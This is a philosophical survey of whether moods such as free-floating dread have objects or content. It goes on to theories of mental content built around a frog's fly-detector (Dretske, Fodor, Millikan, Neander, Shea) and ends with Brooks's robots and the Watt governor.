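Kind points out that this idea has two versions. In one, the mood is directed at a changing series of things. The uncle dreads the letter on the mat, then the ringing telephone, then his sister's footsteps. This version fits the rest of his morning well enough, but it fits the moment of waking badly, because he already feels dread when the room is dark and he is attending to almost nothing. In the other version, his dread is directed at the world as a whole, not at any particular thing in it.

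Mendelovici (2013), in *Intentionalism about moods*, accepts that some moods may be directed at the world but argues that others aren't. Simply being sad feels different from being sad about everything, which a person would express by saying that everything is terrible. This difference is hard to explain on the theory that all sadness without a particular object is directed at the world. She also thinks the theory makes moods too intellectual, since it requires anyone in a mood to represent the whole world or at least an unspecified something. An infant can presumably be fretful without being able to do that.

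A defender could answer the second objection by proposing a more modest object for moods. Mitchell (2018), in *The Intentionality and Intelligibility of Moods*, holds that a mood is directed at the person's total environment, which it presents in a good or bad light. Cassaghi explains that Mitchell means the totality of the person's relations to things, including past, future and merely possible ones. This is hardly easier for an infant to represent, unless the infant can respond to how things are going for it overall without picking out the totality as an object.

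On Uriah Kriegel's 2019 account, the object of a mood is "things in general". He connects the diffuse character of moods with their representing things indiscriminately. If we read "in general" as we do in "dogs bark in general", the account has the advantage of allowing exceptions. The uncle can admit that the kettle is harmless and still find things in general threatening. On a theory in which he finds *everything* threatening, either he contradicts himself or his dread persists despite what he knows about the kettle. But Kriegel's account is also open to Mendelovici's objection about sadness, since feeling bad about things in general seems to differ from just feeling bad.

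*Not in the Mood for Intentionalism* (2017) calls the redescription of undirected moods as directed at everything "quite unsatisfying". The redescription does look ad hoc if the only reason to adopt it is that every conscious state must have an object. Kenny's observation that everything seems black to a depressed man gives it some independent support. But things might seem black *because* he is depressed, in which case the mood comes first and becomes directed at things only afterwards.

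### Dread of one's own body

Michael Tye proposed in 1995 that moods represent the state of the person's own body. At any time, he suggested, the body is in balance within a certain range of physical states, and a mood is a sensory response to leaving that range. The uncle's dread would then represent the disturbed condition of his body, much as a pain may represent damage to a finger. The dread would be accurate if his body were disturbed and a misrepresentation if it weren't.

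This fits an attack of terror better than it fits a mood. R. M. Bucke's patient, whom James discussed, had a violently pounding heart and could hardly fail to notice it. Kind contrasts a driver's anger with an irritable mood that lasts for days. When another car cuts the driver off, she feels her face flush and her hands tremble. In the irritable mood, she feels on edge and ready to snap, but she isn't aware of any particular state of her body. Her body may well be out of balance, but Kind argues that this wouldn't explain what being irritable is like for her.

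Goldie thinks an emotional experience includes both bodily feelings, which are directed at the body, and what he calls feelings towards, which are directed at the world. He treats moods as a more diffuse form of emotion, so on his account the uncle would have both kinds of feeling. But the dread doesn't seem to come in two parts, so Goldie would have to explain how the two kinds make up one feeling.

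### Threat that belongs to nothing

Mendelovici's own account starts from emotions. When a woman fears a dog, her experience presents the dog as scary, and the scariness seems to belong entirely to the dog. Mendelovici calls scariness and similar qualities affective properties. She thinks the same property is present in the uncle's dread but is "unbound", meaning that it isn't attached to anything. His experience represents threat, or something like it, without representing anything as threatening.

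Her first premise is that a mood and the corresponding emotion have the same affective quality. Free-floating fear feels like fear of a dog, and a man in an irritable mood easily becomes irritated at his brother, as if the same irritation had acquired an object. Her second premise is that in emotions these qualities are represented properties. It follows that they are represented properties in moods too.

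On this account, the uncle's dread has a content but no object, whereas Twardowski held that every presentation has both, even if the object doesn't exist. Of these accounts, only this one fits the uncle's own report and still treats his dread as a representation.

It is hard to say what representing an unbound property amounts to. Mendelovici compares it to having the idea of a cat come to mind without thinking that anything is a cat. Kind suspects that the uncle's experience would amount to "there is scariness about", which attaches the scariness to something he can't identify. If so, his dread would have an object, the indeterminate something that Husserl and Rossi describe.

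The argument is also weaker than it looks. Mendelovici calls scariness a represented property because it attaches to the dog, and she makes the same point about colour. We count blueness as something an experience represents because we experience the sea as blue, and we never experience blueness without experiencing something as blue. In moods the quality doesn't attach to anything, so that evidence is missing, and she admits that the support is indirect. A philosopher who thinks dread is a bare feeling can accept her first premise and say that fear of a dog combines that same feeling with a thought of the dog. This would explain just as well why irritable people find things to be irritated at.

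Another difficulty is whether the dread could ever be wrong. In *Pure Intentionalism About Moods and Emotions* (2013), Mendelovici argues that nothing in the world has these affective properties. On this view, the woman's fear always misrepresents the dog, however dangerous the dog is, and the fear is appropriate only in some other way, for instance because it makes her run. The uncle's dread doesn't attribute the property to anything, so it doesn't misrepresent anything, just as the bare idea of a cat isn't false when there are no cats in the room.

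### What the object leaves out

Kind grants, at least for the sake of argument, that moods represent something, although she is sometimes taken to deny it. She denies that what a mood represents fixes how it feels. Her opponents hold that how an experience feels consists entirely in what it represents, so any change in one brings a change in the other.

Kind imagines an elated woman walking through a city. The shabby shopfront, the sour neighbour and the overflowing dumpster all seem wonderful to her. If her elation is directed at each of them in turn, its content changes from minute to minute, yet the elation may feel the same throughout. Kind also describes a new father rocking his daughter to sleep. His elation deepens as he rocks her, but she needn't seem any more wonderful to him than before. Similarly, a person can say without contradiction that the world looks blacker today although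 her depression is no worse.

These reports could make sense without ever being true. The depressed person compares today's feeling with her memory of yesterday's, and she could easily be wrong about a small difference. The father's case is more convincing because he compares two moments that are close together. Even so, a theorist could say that his daughter does seem more wonderful to him, in a way he hasn't noticed.

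Kind's other argument is about attention. If you try to attend to your visual experience of a tree, you end up attending to the tree's colours and shape. This is called the transparency of experience, and it is a main reason for thinking that visual experience is nothing more than representation. But if the uncle attends to his dread, he finds the dread itself. Kind claims only that this takes away her opponents' best reason for extending their theory to moods, not that it refutes them.

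So even if the uncle's dread has an object, there may be something in the dread that no object accounts for. James had relied on the same possibility when he distinguished the quality *q* of his lone feeling from anything the feeling might know.

### Moods as readiness

The accounts so far try to describe the dread at the moment of waking. Other philosophers describe a mood by its effects on the rest of the mind. Kind reports Carolyn Price's view that fear helps a person deal with a present threat, while a fearful mood adapts them to surroundings where threats are likely. The uncle isn't afraid of anything yet, but he will be startled by a noise he would normally ignore.

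Price gives the mood a content as well, and *'Fearish' Moods* argues that she shouldn't. It describes moods as pre-intentional: they aren't about anything themselves, but they shape the range of directed states a person is likely to have. The uncle's dread would be like the sensitivity setting on a smoke alarm. A high setting makes the alarm go off at burnt toast, but the setting doesn't indicate that there is smoke. This account explains why he can't find an object for his dread and why it so readily attaches to the tax bill.

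It does less to explain why the dread feels like anything before it has attached to something. *What Makes Up a Mood Experience?* proposes that the feel of a mood consists wholly in changes to how one's other experiences feel. The uncle's dread would then lie in how the ceiling looks, how the pipes sound and how the thought of breakfast strikes him. This view is harder to defend when he has hardly any other experiences. The dread should then be faint, but people who wake in the dark with a feeling of dread don't describe it as faint.

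Cassaghi goes further and denies that moods have a feel of their own. Moods can then be undirected without contradicting the view that a state's feel depends on its content. But the uncle says that he *feels* dread, so Cassaghi has to attribute the feeling to something that accompanies the mood, such as a tightness in the chest or a fleeting anxious thought. That may be right for a month-long depression, during which the person is often asleep or absorbed in other things. It is less plausible for a dread that is, as far as the uncle can tell, only a feeling.

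The readiness account seems to explain more about waking up anxious about nothing than its rivals do, with fewer assumptions. It doesn't explain the quality of the feeling, but if Kind is right, no rival does either.

### Reports of awareness without content

Meditators in several traditions describe a state with less content than dread, which at least has a definite character. They report being awake and aware but having no thoughts, perceptions or sense of self. Writers often call this state pure awareness and describe it as contentless. If that description is accurate, the state is a better candidate for a mental state without an object than any mood.

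Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, asked meditators 92 questions about experiences of pure awareness. The online survey ran in five languages between January and April 2020. The researchers emailed committed practitioners, asked them to pass on the link, and then advertised through social media and meditation groups. Respondents who said they had experienced pure awareness chose one occasion and answered every question about it by moving a slider from 0 to 100. The questions covered, for example, whether they had thoughts or experienced time passing, and whether there was a sense of self.

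Of the 3,627 responses, 1,403 were complete enough to use. The respondents' median age was 52. About 77 per cent meditated regularly, the median length of practice was ten years, and more than half lived in Germany. Of the 2,466 people who answered the opening question, 91.5 per cent said they had had the experience at least once. That figure reflects how the survey recruited its respondents and isn't an estimate for meditators in general.

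The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. They chose twelve groups, which accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the answers. One group concerned time, effort and desire, another peace and silence, and another emptiness and awareness without a self. People who reported more effort and a stronger sense of time tended to report less peace and less emptiness. Respondents gave a median answer of 80 out of 100 when asked whether this was the simplest kind of conscious experience they knew.

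The model fitted the answers only moderately well. On one standard index, where .95 counts as good, it scored .875, or .707 when the researchers allowed each question to belong to only one group. Statistical adjustments raised these scores to .946 and .849. The model did better on other standard measures. The survey also asked almost the same question about "radiance" twice, and only about half the respondents gave two answers within ten points of each other.

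These results describe how meditators' answers correlate. They don't show that anyone had an experience without content, and the study wasn't designed to show it. Gamma and Metzinger allowed for pure awareness to occur alongside thoughts and perceptions, and one of their twelve groups concerns thoughts and feelings while another concerns sensory perception. A more direct test would look for respondents who answered zero to every question about thoughts, images, emotions and sensations. Gamma and Metzinger (2024), in *Correction*, give an address for the full data, which include the answers needed for this test.

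Even a respondent like that would be reporting from memory, possibly decades later. Gamma and Metzinger discuss this and other weaknesses. Respondents may have chosen their most dramatic experience over their most typical one. Many had studied traditions that teach what pure awareness is supposed to be like, and may have described what they were taught rather than what they experienced. Remembering a state without a self is also puzzling. A person who says "I was there, and I had no sense of being anyone" is remembering the episode as their own, so the memory includes something that the episode, by their account, lacked.

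Gamma and Metzinger nevertheless write of empirical evidence that self-awareness without an ego actually exists. The survey is good evidence that many experienced meditators are willing to describe their experience in that way. But agreement among the respondents can't show that the descriptions are accurate if they learned them from the same books.

Even if the reports are accurate, it doesn't follow that the state has no object. Gamma and Metzinger define pure awareness as the experience of being aware of awareness itself, and they asked meditators whether "awareness itself" was "the only content of awareness". In Brentano's terms, the meditators would have lost the primary object and kept the secondary one, which is the state itself. To find a state with no object at all, one would need a report of awareness that was not of anything, including itself, and it is hard to see how anyone could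 remember such a state well enough to report it.

### Whether a mood is cognitive

The accounts differ mainly over whether the uncle's dread could be cognitive in the first sense, as knowledge of something, and much less over whether it could be cognitive in the second sense, as something that helps to explain intelligent behaviour.

| What the dread is, according to the account | Could it be knowledge of something? | Could it help explain intelligent behaviour? |
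|---|---|---|
| Directed at the world, one's environment or things in general (Crane, Mitchell, Kriegel) | Yes, if they really are threatening | Yes |
| Directed at the state of the body (Tye) | Yes, if the body really is disturbed | Yes |
| A representation of threat that belongs to nothing (Mendelovici) | No, since there is nothing for it to be right about | Yes |
| A readiness for other states (*'Fearish' Moods*) | No | Yes, unless everything cognitive must have content |
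| A bare feeling | No | Only if the feeling affects what he notices or does |

A "yes" in the middle column requires more than a match between mood and surroundings. If the uncle lives in a city under bombardment and wakes with dread because of the coffee, his dread fits his surroundings by luck, and few people would call it knowledge. The dread would have to respond to the danger in some way. Mitchell thinks some moods meet a standard like this, because we experience them as intelligible responses to our situation and they can be appropriate in the way a well-founded belief is.

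*Why Would Moods Be Intentional?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, uses this to argue against accounts on which moods represent nothing. It concedes that showing moods *can* fit into a theory on which they represent things doesn't show that they *must*. But we assess moods as fitting or unfitting, as when we tell a friend that his gloom is uncalled for, or think another friend's cheerfulness out of place at a funeral. It argues that we could do this only if moods presented things as being a certain way, which we could then compare with how things are, and concludes that moods represent something.

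This argument is better than redescribing undirected moods as directed at the world, because it starts from the fact that people assess moods, whatever theory they hold. But we also assess things that represent nothing. A smoke alarm's setting can be too sensitive for a kitchen and about right for a hotel corridor, and a guard can be too tense for a quiet night. Similarly, the uncle's dread could be unsuited to a safe farmhouse without presenting the farmhouse as dangerous. The argument needs cases in which a mood is *mistaken*, not merely unsuitable or bad for the person who has it. Telling the gloomy friend that things aren't as bad as he thinks isn't clearly such a case, because it corrects his thoughts and we can't assume that it also corrects his mood.

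In the second sense, the accounts mostly agree, because the dread can affect the uncle's thinking whether it is directed at the world or at nothing. On the readiness account, it alters his states that do have objects, so he hears a creaking stair as a possible intruder and assumes a letter from the bank is bad news before he opens it.

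## Theories of what gives an internal state its content, 1981 to 2018

The uncle's dread can be mistaken only if it has content, and the dispute over moods did not settle what gives any state its content. Philosophers have worked on that question since the late 1970s, mostly by studying states much simpler than dread. A favourite example is the state of a frog's nervous system that makes the frog snap at flies.

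The example comes from experiments that Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published in 1959. Richmond (2025) reports in *What really lives in the swamp?* that they observed that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at any small object that moves like an insect. They also recorded from the nerve fibres that presumably drive this behaviour. The fibres responded to a dummy with only the rough size and shape of a fly, but not when the dummy stopped moving against its background.

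The frog's state might represent a fly, or food, or anything small, dark and moving. Which of these it represents determines which of the frog's snaps are mistakes. If the state represents a fly, a frog that swallows a passing airgun pellet has misrepresented the pellet. The frog has represented the pellet correctly if the state represents anything small, dark and moving, even though the pellet isn't food.

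The sign "%" means per cent because people use it that way, but nobody uses a frog's nerve fibres as signs, so convention can't determine what their activity represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that causal theories aim to show how a state can be about something without relying on such conventions. They therefore can't assume that anybody already means, intends or interprets anything.

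### Information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the American philosopher Fred Dretske based content on information. He defined a state as carrying the information that there is a fly if and only if the probability of a fly is 1, given the state and certain background conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* retells his example of a doorbell, whose ringing indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If squirrels began ringing doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts, the ringing would no longer indicate that someone was at the door.

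Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that other philosophers require only that the state make it more likely that a fly is present, or define information using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that lets us calculate how much information a state carries.

Suppose a fly is present half the time, and the frog's state fires in 90 per cent of the cases with a fly and 10 per cent of the cases without one. In 100 cases it fires 45 times when there is a fly and 5 times when there isn't. Someone who knows nothing about the state has even odds on whether there is a fly, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who knows that it fired can be 90 per cent sure that there is a fly, and someone who knows that it didn't can be 90 per cent sure that there isn't. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is:

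−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

So the state carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about whether there is a fly.

Another frog could have a detector wired the opposite way, which fires in 10 per cent of the cases with a fly and 90 per cent of the cases without one. The calculation again gives 0.53 bits. If firing represents a fly in both frogs, 5 of the first frog's 50 firings are wrong, and so are 45 of the second frog's 50. If firing represents the *absence* of a fly in the second frog, only 5 of its firings are wrong. The quantity of information is the same on either reading, so it doesn't determine which firings are errors.

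The two detectors do differ in whether firing raises the probability of a fly. In the first frog, firing raises that probability from 50 to 90 per cent, and in the other it lowers it to 10 per cent. But firing also raises the probability of everything that tends to come with flies, such as food and small moving things. *Locating representations in the brain*, an introduction to papers by philosophers and neuroscientists, points out that when the state fires, "there is a fly or an eagle" is more probable than "there is a fly", although nobody thinks the state is about flies or eagles.

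### A fly, or a fly or a bee

On Dretske's strict definition, neither detector carries the information that there is a fly, because the definition requires a probability of 100 per cent, not 90. But suppose that all 5 of the first frog's stray firings were at bees, and that there were no other bees about. Then there was a fly or a bee every time the state fired, so on the strict definition it carries the information that there is a fly or a bee. It also carries about 0.76 bits of information about whether there is a fly or a bee, which is more than it carries about flies alone. So if we take the state's content to be whatever it correlates with most closely, we choose "fly or bee", and none of its firings count as mistakes.

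If a state represents whatever causes it, it can never be in error. Whenever something unexpected sets off the state, that thing counts as part of what the state represents, so the apparent error becomes a correct detection. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984.

A related problem concerns distance. A fly causes the frog's state by reflecting light that forms a pattern on the retina, and the state correlates more reliably with that pattern than with the fly. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, argue that a theory has to solve both problems together, and call this "the hard problem" for theories that use only probabilities.

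Dretske first tried to explain error with a learning period, during which a teacher makes sure that only the right things set off an animal's internal state. What the state indicates by the end of training becomes its content, and later firings at other things are errors. Fodor objected that no clear line separates learning from having learned. He also asked what would have happened if the teacher had shown the animal something else just before training ended. If a frog trained on flies has a state that fires at a bee the day after training, the state would also have fired at a bee the day before, so we could equally say that the frog had learned to detect flies or bees, rather than just flies. The teacher didn't intend this, but we can't use the teacher's intentions to settle the state's content, because intentions themselves have content, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

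### Causal dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he published in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised in 1990, starts from the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses. People sometimes take a fox for a dog in poor light, but only because dogs make people think of dogs. Dogs would still do so if nobody ever mistook a fox for one. People can also think of dogs without making a mistake when no dog is present, as when someone asks what kind of animal Fido is, and this too depends on the link between dogs and the thought.

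On this theory, a state means *fly* if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that flies cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because flies do, and flies don't cause the state because the other thing does.
3. This dependence holds at each moment, and isn't merely a matter of which link came first.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean food.

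Fodor's theory works badly for the frog. Flies and bees both set off the frog's state because they are small, dark and moving. If we altered the frog's eye so that flies no longer set it off, bees wouldn't either, and vice versa. Because the dependence runs both ways, the theory implies that the state means neither *fly* nor *bee*. The dependence runs only one way between flies and the pattern they produce on the retina. If flies changed their appearance, they could stop setting off the state while the pattern still did, but if the pattern stopped setting it off, flies would too. Fodor's conditions therefore seem to make the state represent a pattern on the frog's own retina.

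Fodor could concede the example of the frog. He denied that paramecia, single-celled animals that back away from obstacles, represent those obstacles, because they can't respond selectively. But people also see dogs through retinal patterns, and many different patterns can produce the same recognition. If no single pattern is essential, there may be no basic link on which all the others depend.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised another difficulty in 1994. A surgeon with an electrode could presumably set off almost any brain state, whether or not dogs or flies could. The link between electrode and state doesn't depend on any other link, so few brain states would meet the second condition. It is also hard to say why foxes should set off a state *only because* dogs do, unless the state already means *dog* and people mistake foxes for dogs. The theory can't use that explanation, because it was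 supposed to explain meaning without relying on it.

### Function

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau proposed a different solution in 1984, based on a state's function, or what it is supposed to do. A thing's function, in this sense, is what earlier things of the same type did that led natural selection to preserve the type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. A heart that can't pump still has that function. Similarly, a state that is supposed to occur when a fly is present still has that function when it occurs without one.

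The appeal to function is meant to exclude bees from what the frog's detector represents. Suppose that flies fed the frog's ancestors, while bees only stung them. Frogs then still have the detector partly because it made their ancestors snap at flies, not because it made them snap at bees, even if bees have always set it off. Function also settles the case of the oppositely wired frog, whose tongue shoots out when the detector is inactive. In that frog, the detector is supposed to be inactive when a fly is present.

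For Millikan, a state's content depends on its "consumer", the part of the animal that uses it. The consumer of the frog's state is its prey-catching system. The state's content is what had to be true on the occasions when using the state helped that system do what natural selection preserved it for. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the state means *frog food*. A state doesn't have to be reliable to have content. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. The slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, provided that diving saved enough beavers.

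Millikan's theory may put too much into a state's content. A frog needs oxygen and gravity as well as food, and an infected fly wouldn't have done it any good. Millikan can exclude oxygen and gravity because they don't vary with the state. But infection varies from fly to fly, so her critics say she is committed to a content like *food that isn't infected, with no crow standing by*.

In 1992, Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see something red, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps kimu away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. But a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly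 approach a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts this result. She replies that a theory based only on causes can't explain how an animal represents things it can't sense, such as whether a plant is nutritious.

Karen Neander looked instead at the system that produces the state. In her theory, a perceptual state represents what that system has the function of responding to when it produces the state. Frogs' eyes have never responded to nutrition, so natural selection can't have favoured them for doing so. It favoured them for responding to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the frog's state represents. Neander excludes the pattern on the retina because the visual system responds to it as a means of responding to the thing outside. Similarly, the kimu's state represents red.

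On Neander's theory, the frog isn't wrong about the pellet or about a bee. Some philosophers thought this left no room for error, but she can count it as misrepresentation when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

Fodor objected that natural selection can't favor responding to flies over responding to small, dark, moving things if the two always go together where frogs live. The usual reply is that even when two things always occur together, only one may have caused the selection, as the heart's pumping did and its thumping did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because responding to small, dark, moving things and getting food both helped its ancestors survive, and they got food by responding to such things. Dretske, who had adopted a theory of function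 by 1986, found the same difficulty in bacteria that use tiny internal magnets to swim down to water without oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We can call this an error about oxygen or a correct response to the local magnetic field.

Function narrows the disjunction problem but doesn't solve it alone. It excludes causes that played no part in selection, and Millikan and Neander add different rules for choosing among the rest. Neander's rule fits the science of vision better, because the content it assigns includes only what the 1959 experiments found the fibres responding to. Millikan's rule explains why snapping benefits the frog. They may be describing different parts of the frog, in which case both could be right.

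### The swamp frog

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks, talks and seems to think. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so if content depends on history, none of his states has any content.

Suppose the lightning makes a frog instead, and it snaps at the first fly it sees, as an ordinary frog would. If function comes only from evolution, its internal state doesn't represent the fly, and it makes no mistake if it snaps at a pellet. That conclusion may be acceptable for a frog, but many philosophers find it unbelievable for Swampman, who can discuss whether to change careers.

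Millikan and Neander accept the conclusion but deny that it matters. They treat representation as a kind that science studies, like a species, whose members resemble each other for a reason. Real frogs are alike because they share a history, while the swamp frog resembles them only by luck or because philosophers stipulated that it does. It doesn't belong to any frog species, and in their view it doesn't represent anything either.

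Other philosophers broaden the relevant history to include learning and survival during an individual's life, so Swampman's states may acquire content within hours. Richmond answers that we can send Swampman to the laboratory before then. Richmond also asks what evolution contributes to these theories if a few hours of individual history can replace all of it.

Richmond agrees with Millikan that Swampman is useless as an example of something that represents, but he thinks the case has another use. Scientists find out what a frog responds to by removing features of its prey one at a time, until it is snapping at cardboard. The test is informative even though cardboard isn't a real fly. In the same way, he argues, we can remove the history from a creature and see whether scientific explanations of its behaviour still work. He imagines sending Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another,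 without telling the scientists which is which. Both laboratories would run the same tests, attribute the same representations and predict behaviour equally well. If so, those explanations don't rely on history. And if the role of representation in science decides what representation is, as Millikan's side holds, history shouldn't be part of its definition.

Richmond's argument avoids the reply about kinds because it doesn't assume that Swampman represents anything, but it is weaker on error. Both laboratories could explain how a frog's nerves move its tongue, but they need a standard of success to call a snap at a pellet a *mistake*. Scientists who didn't know where the swamp frog came from might take that standard from ordinary frogs, and would then be relying on those frogs' history without noticing.

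Richmond says that researchers can describe behaviour without calling it successful, or use a notion of success that doesn't involve selection. He cites Louise Antony's remark that an oncologist would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp. For the frog, an obvious standard is whether its food keeps it alive, which pellets won't do wherever the frog came from. But a theory of content that used this standard would still depend on function, defined by what keeps this frog alive instead of what kept its ancestors alive.

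### Structural correspondence

The theories so far mostly explain the content of one state at a time. A map, by contrast, represents places through relations among its marks that match the relations among the places. Robert Cummins, William Ramsey, and Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski have developed accounts on which some internal states represent in this way. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder 2023) gives the example of rats, which have cells in and around the hippocampus that respond to particular places. The strength of the connections between these cells corresponds to the distances between features of the rat's surroundings, and the rat uses this correspondence to find its way.

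Suppose a frog has a row of cells, one for each direction a fly can come from, arranged in the same order as the directions.

Such matches are too easy to find. The row of cells also matches the hours of the morning, and the pebbles on the bank ordered from lightest to heaviest. If two collections have the same number of members, we can pair their members and define a relation in one collection that copies any relation in the other. Requiring the relations to be physical helps only a little, because physical things stand in so many physical relations. Matching is also symmetric, so if it were enough for representation, the pebbles would represent the frog's cells.

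Chance matches are a practical problem too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger neural networks offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When Gröger's team allowed for this, many of the similarities others had reported between networks disappeared.

The usual remedy is to require that the system use the match. When the third cell in the row fires, the frog's tongue shoots in the third direction. If we swapped the connections of two cells, the frog would miss, but rearranging the pebbles wouldn't change how many flies it caught. Of the two matches, only the one with directions helps explain how the frog gets fed. This combination of resemblance and use recalls James's formula for perception.

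Gładziejewski added two conditions in 2015. The system must be able to use the representation when what it represents isn't there, as rats do when they plan a route, and it must be able to detect when the representation is wrong. A frog that uses its row of cells only to aim at a fly in front of it doesn't meet the first condition. Lee and Calder allow that the frog might represent in some other way.

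Marco Facchin argued in 2021 that the conditions are too weak even with these additions. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its positions matches the order of the temperatures, and the thermostat exploits this match to control the heating. Facchin claims that every such detector exploits some structural match, and that some also meet the added conditions. But he and Ramsey deny that simple detectors represent anything. Nobody thinks a gun's firing pin represents the trigger, even though its position varies with the trigger's.

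Lee and Calder offer several replies, including that a map differs from a thermostat in degree and that some detectors do represent. These two seem compatible. A rat's map has many more usable relations than a thermostat has, and it would be odd if representation began at an exact number of them.

Exploitation also doesn't settle which place a map is *of* on a given occasion. If a frog had a map of its pond and someone moved it to another pond, the map would still match the old one. To call the map wrong, we have to say that the frog is now applying it to the new pond. Cummins uses "target" for the thing a representation is applied to, and says that a representation is in error when its content doesn't fit its target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he appears to think that functions determine targets, so his theory needs functions as well as matching structures.

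### A state with nothing to match

When the frog's state fires and nothing is there, Fodor, Millikan and Neander can each say that it has a false content. Information alone doesn't allow this, because on Dretske's 1981 definition, a state that fires without a fly doesn't carry the information that there is one. He therefore needed a learning period, and later functions, to explain error. On theories of structural correspondence, a map of a pond is inaccurate if it doesn't match the pond. But a map that matches no place, and that nobody has applied to one, has no target, so it can't be inaccurate.

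Theories that base content on information or function seem to give thoughts of unicorns no content. Unicorns have never existed, so no internal state has carried information about them or helped anyone's ancestors survive by responding to them. The usual solution is to treat these thoughts as built from thoughts of horses and horns, which do have suitable histories. A thought of a unicorn then specifies what a unicorn would be, even though nothing fits the description. Some philosophers instead accept that "unicorn" refers to nothing. That leaves the old problem of explaining how a thought about Zeus differs from one about Pegasus when neither name refers to anything.

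Fodor can say that unicorns *would* cause thoughts of unicorns if there were any. Lynne Baker objected in 1991 that nothing makes this link more basic than others, such as the link between those thoughts and horses with horns strapped to their heads.

Millikan's theory leads to a different result for the uncle's dread. If free-floating dread helped people's ancestors by making them careful when danger was near, she could treat it like the beaver's slap. It would mean that there is danger, and in a safe farmhouse it would be false. But such dread may be only a by-product of a system for fearing particular things, as the heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping. Then it would have no function of its own and so, on her theory, no content. The uncle can't tell which is true by examining how he feels.

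### Shea's combination

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea combines information, structure and function. On his account, a state gets its content from the exploitable relation to the world that helps explain how the system performs its function. That relation can be a correlation or a structural correspondence. The function can come from natural selection, from learning, or from a behaviour having helped the individual to persist.

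The function of the frog's internal state is to help it catch food. The state correlates with flies, food, small moving things and patterns on the frog's retina, and its row of cells can even be matched to the hours of the morning. But the frog gets fed because the state correlates with food and the cells correspond to directions, so the content is presumably something like *food over there*. If so, firing at a pellet is an error. In a frog wired the opposite way, the cells would represent food by not firing.

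This is still open to dispute, because the frog also catches food by responding to small, dark, moving things. Someone who agrees with Neander will say that this better explains what its visual system does. On Shea's theory, the choice depends on what we want to explain about the frog, which seems right.

As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content when he first appears, but thinks he can acquire it as he interacts with the world and learns from the results. The swamp frog's first snap would represent nothing. After it had lived for a while on the flies it caught, its snapping would help explain why it was still alive, and its states could begin to represent food. This is awkward, because nothing inside the frog has to change between the first snap and the hundredth, but it is less awkward than saying that content can appear only after evolution has acted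 on the frog's descendants. Shea's theory also allows machines to have contents through learning or design, which a theory based only on biological evolution couldn't.

Shea's theory has a narrower aim than Millikan's. *Locating representations in the brain* notes that the theory covers only states of parts of a person or animal, so it doesn't explain the contents of the uncle's beliefs. It also doesn't give content to everything that affects behaviour. Warmth makes a frog's nerves conduct faster, so the frog snaps sooner on a hot day. This speed correlates with the temperature, but if the correlation plays no part in how the frog gets its food, the speed doesn't represent the temperature or anything else.

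## Whether a state can be cognitive without representing, 1991 to 2026

Even if the uncle's dread has no content, it makes him jump at noises and forget what he has just read. It may therefore be cognitive, in the sense that it is part of the processes that explain intelligent behaviour. In the 1980s most researchers in artificial intelligence thought those processes were operations on representations, but Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots that were meant to work without representations.

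Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, describes robots built in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces one kind of activity. In one robot, the bottom layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander off in a new direction every ten seconds or so, and a third looked for distant places and headed for them. The layers ran at the same time and interacted little. Engineers at the time usually gave a robot an internal model of the room and a planner that used the model to work out a route for the motors to follow. Brooks's robots had neither, and they got around ordinary offices without supervision.

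The parts of that robot still passed numbers to each other. About once a second, its sonar produced a new set of distances, which Brooks called a map, and the bottom layer used them to steer. Brooks thought such numbers had no meaning of their own, because interpreting them required looking at both the process that sent them and the process that received them. But Millikan would say much the same of a frog's nerve signals, and she concludes that they do have content. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that shares Brooks's title, quotes his later complaint that critics took him to advocate "absolutely no representation". He had rejected the detailed, general-purpose models of traditional AI, but he allowed partial models of the world. His robots show how much a machine can do without a central model, which is a weaker claim than his title suggests.

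### The Watt governor

In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder made a stronger claim, using a simpler machine as his example. A steam engine that drives spinning machinery has to run at a steady speed, although the fire burns unevenly and the load keeps changing. An engineer could write a program that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the steam valve and moves it. James Watt solved the problem mechanically in the eighteenth century. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

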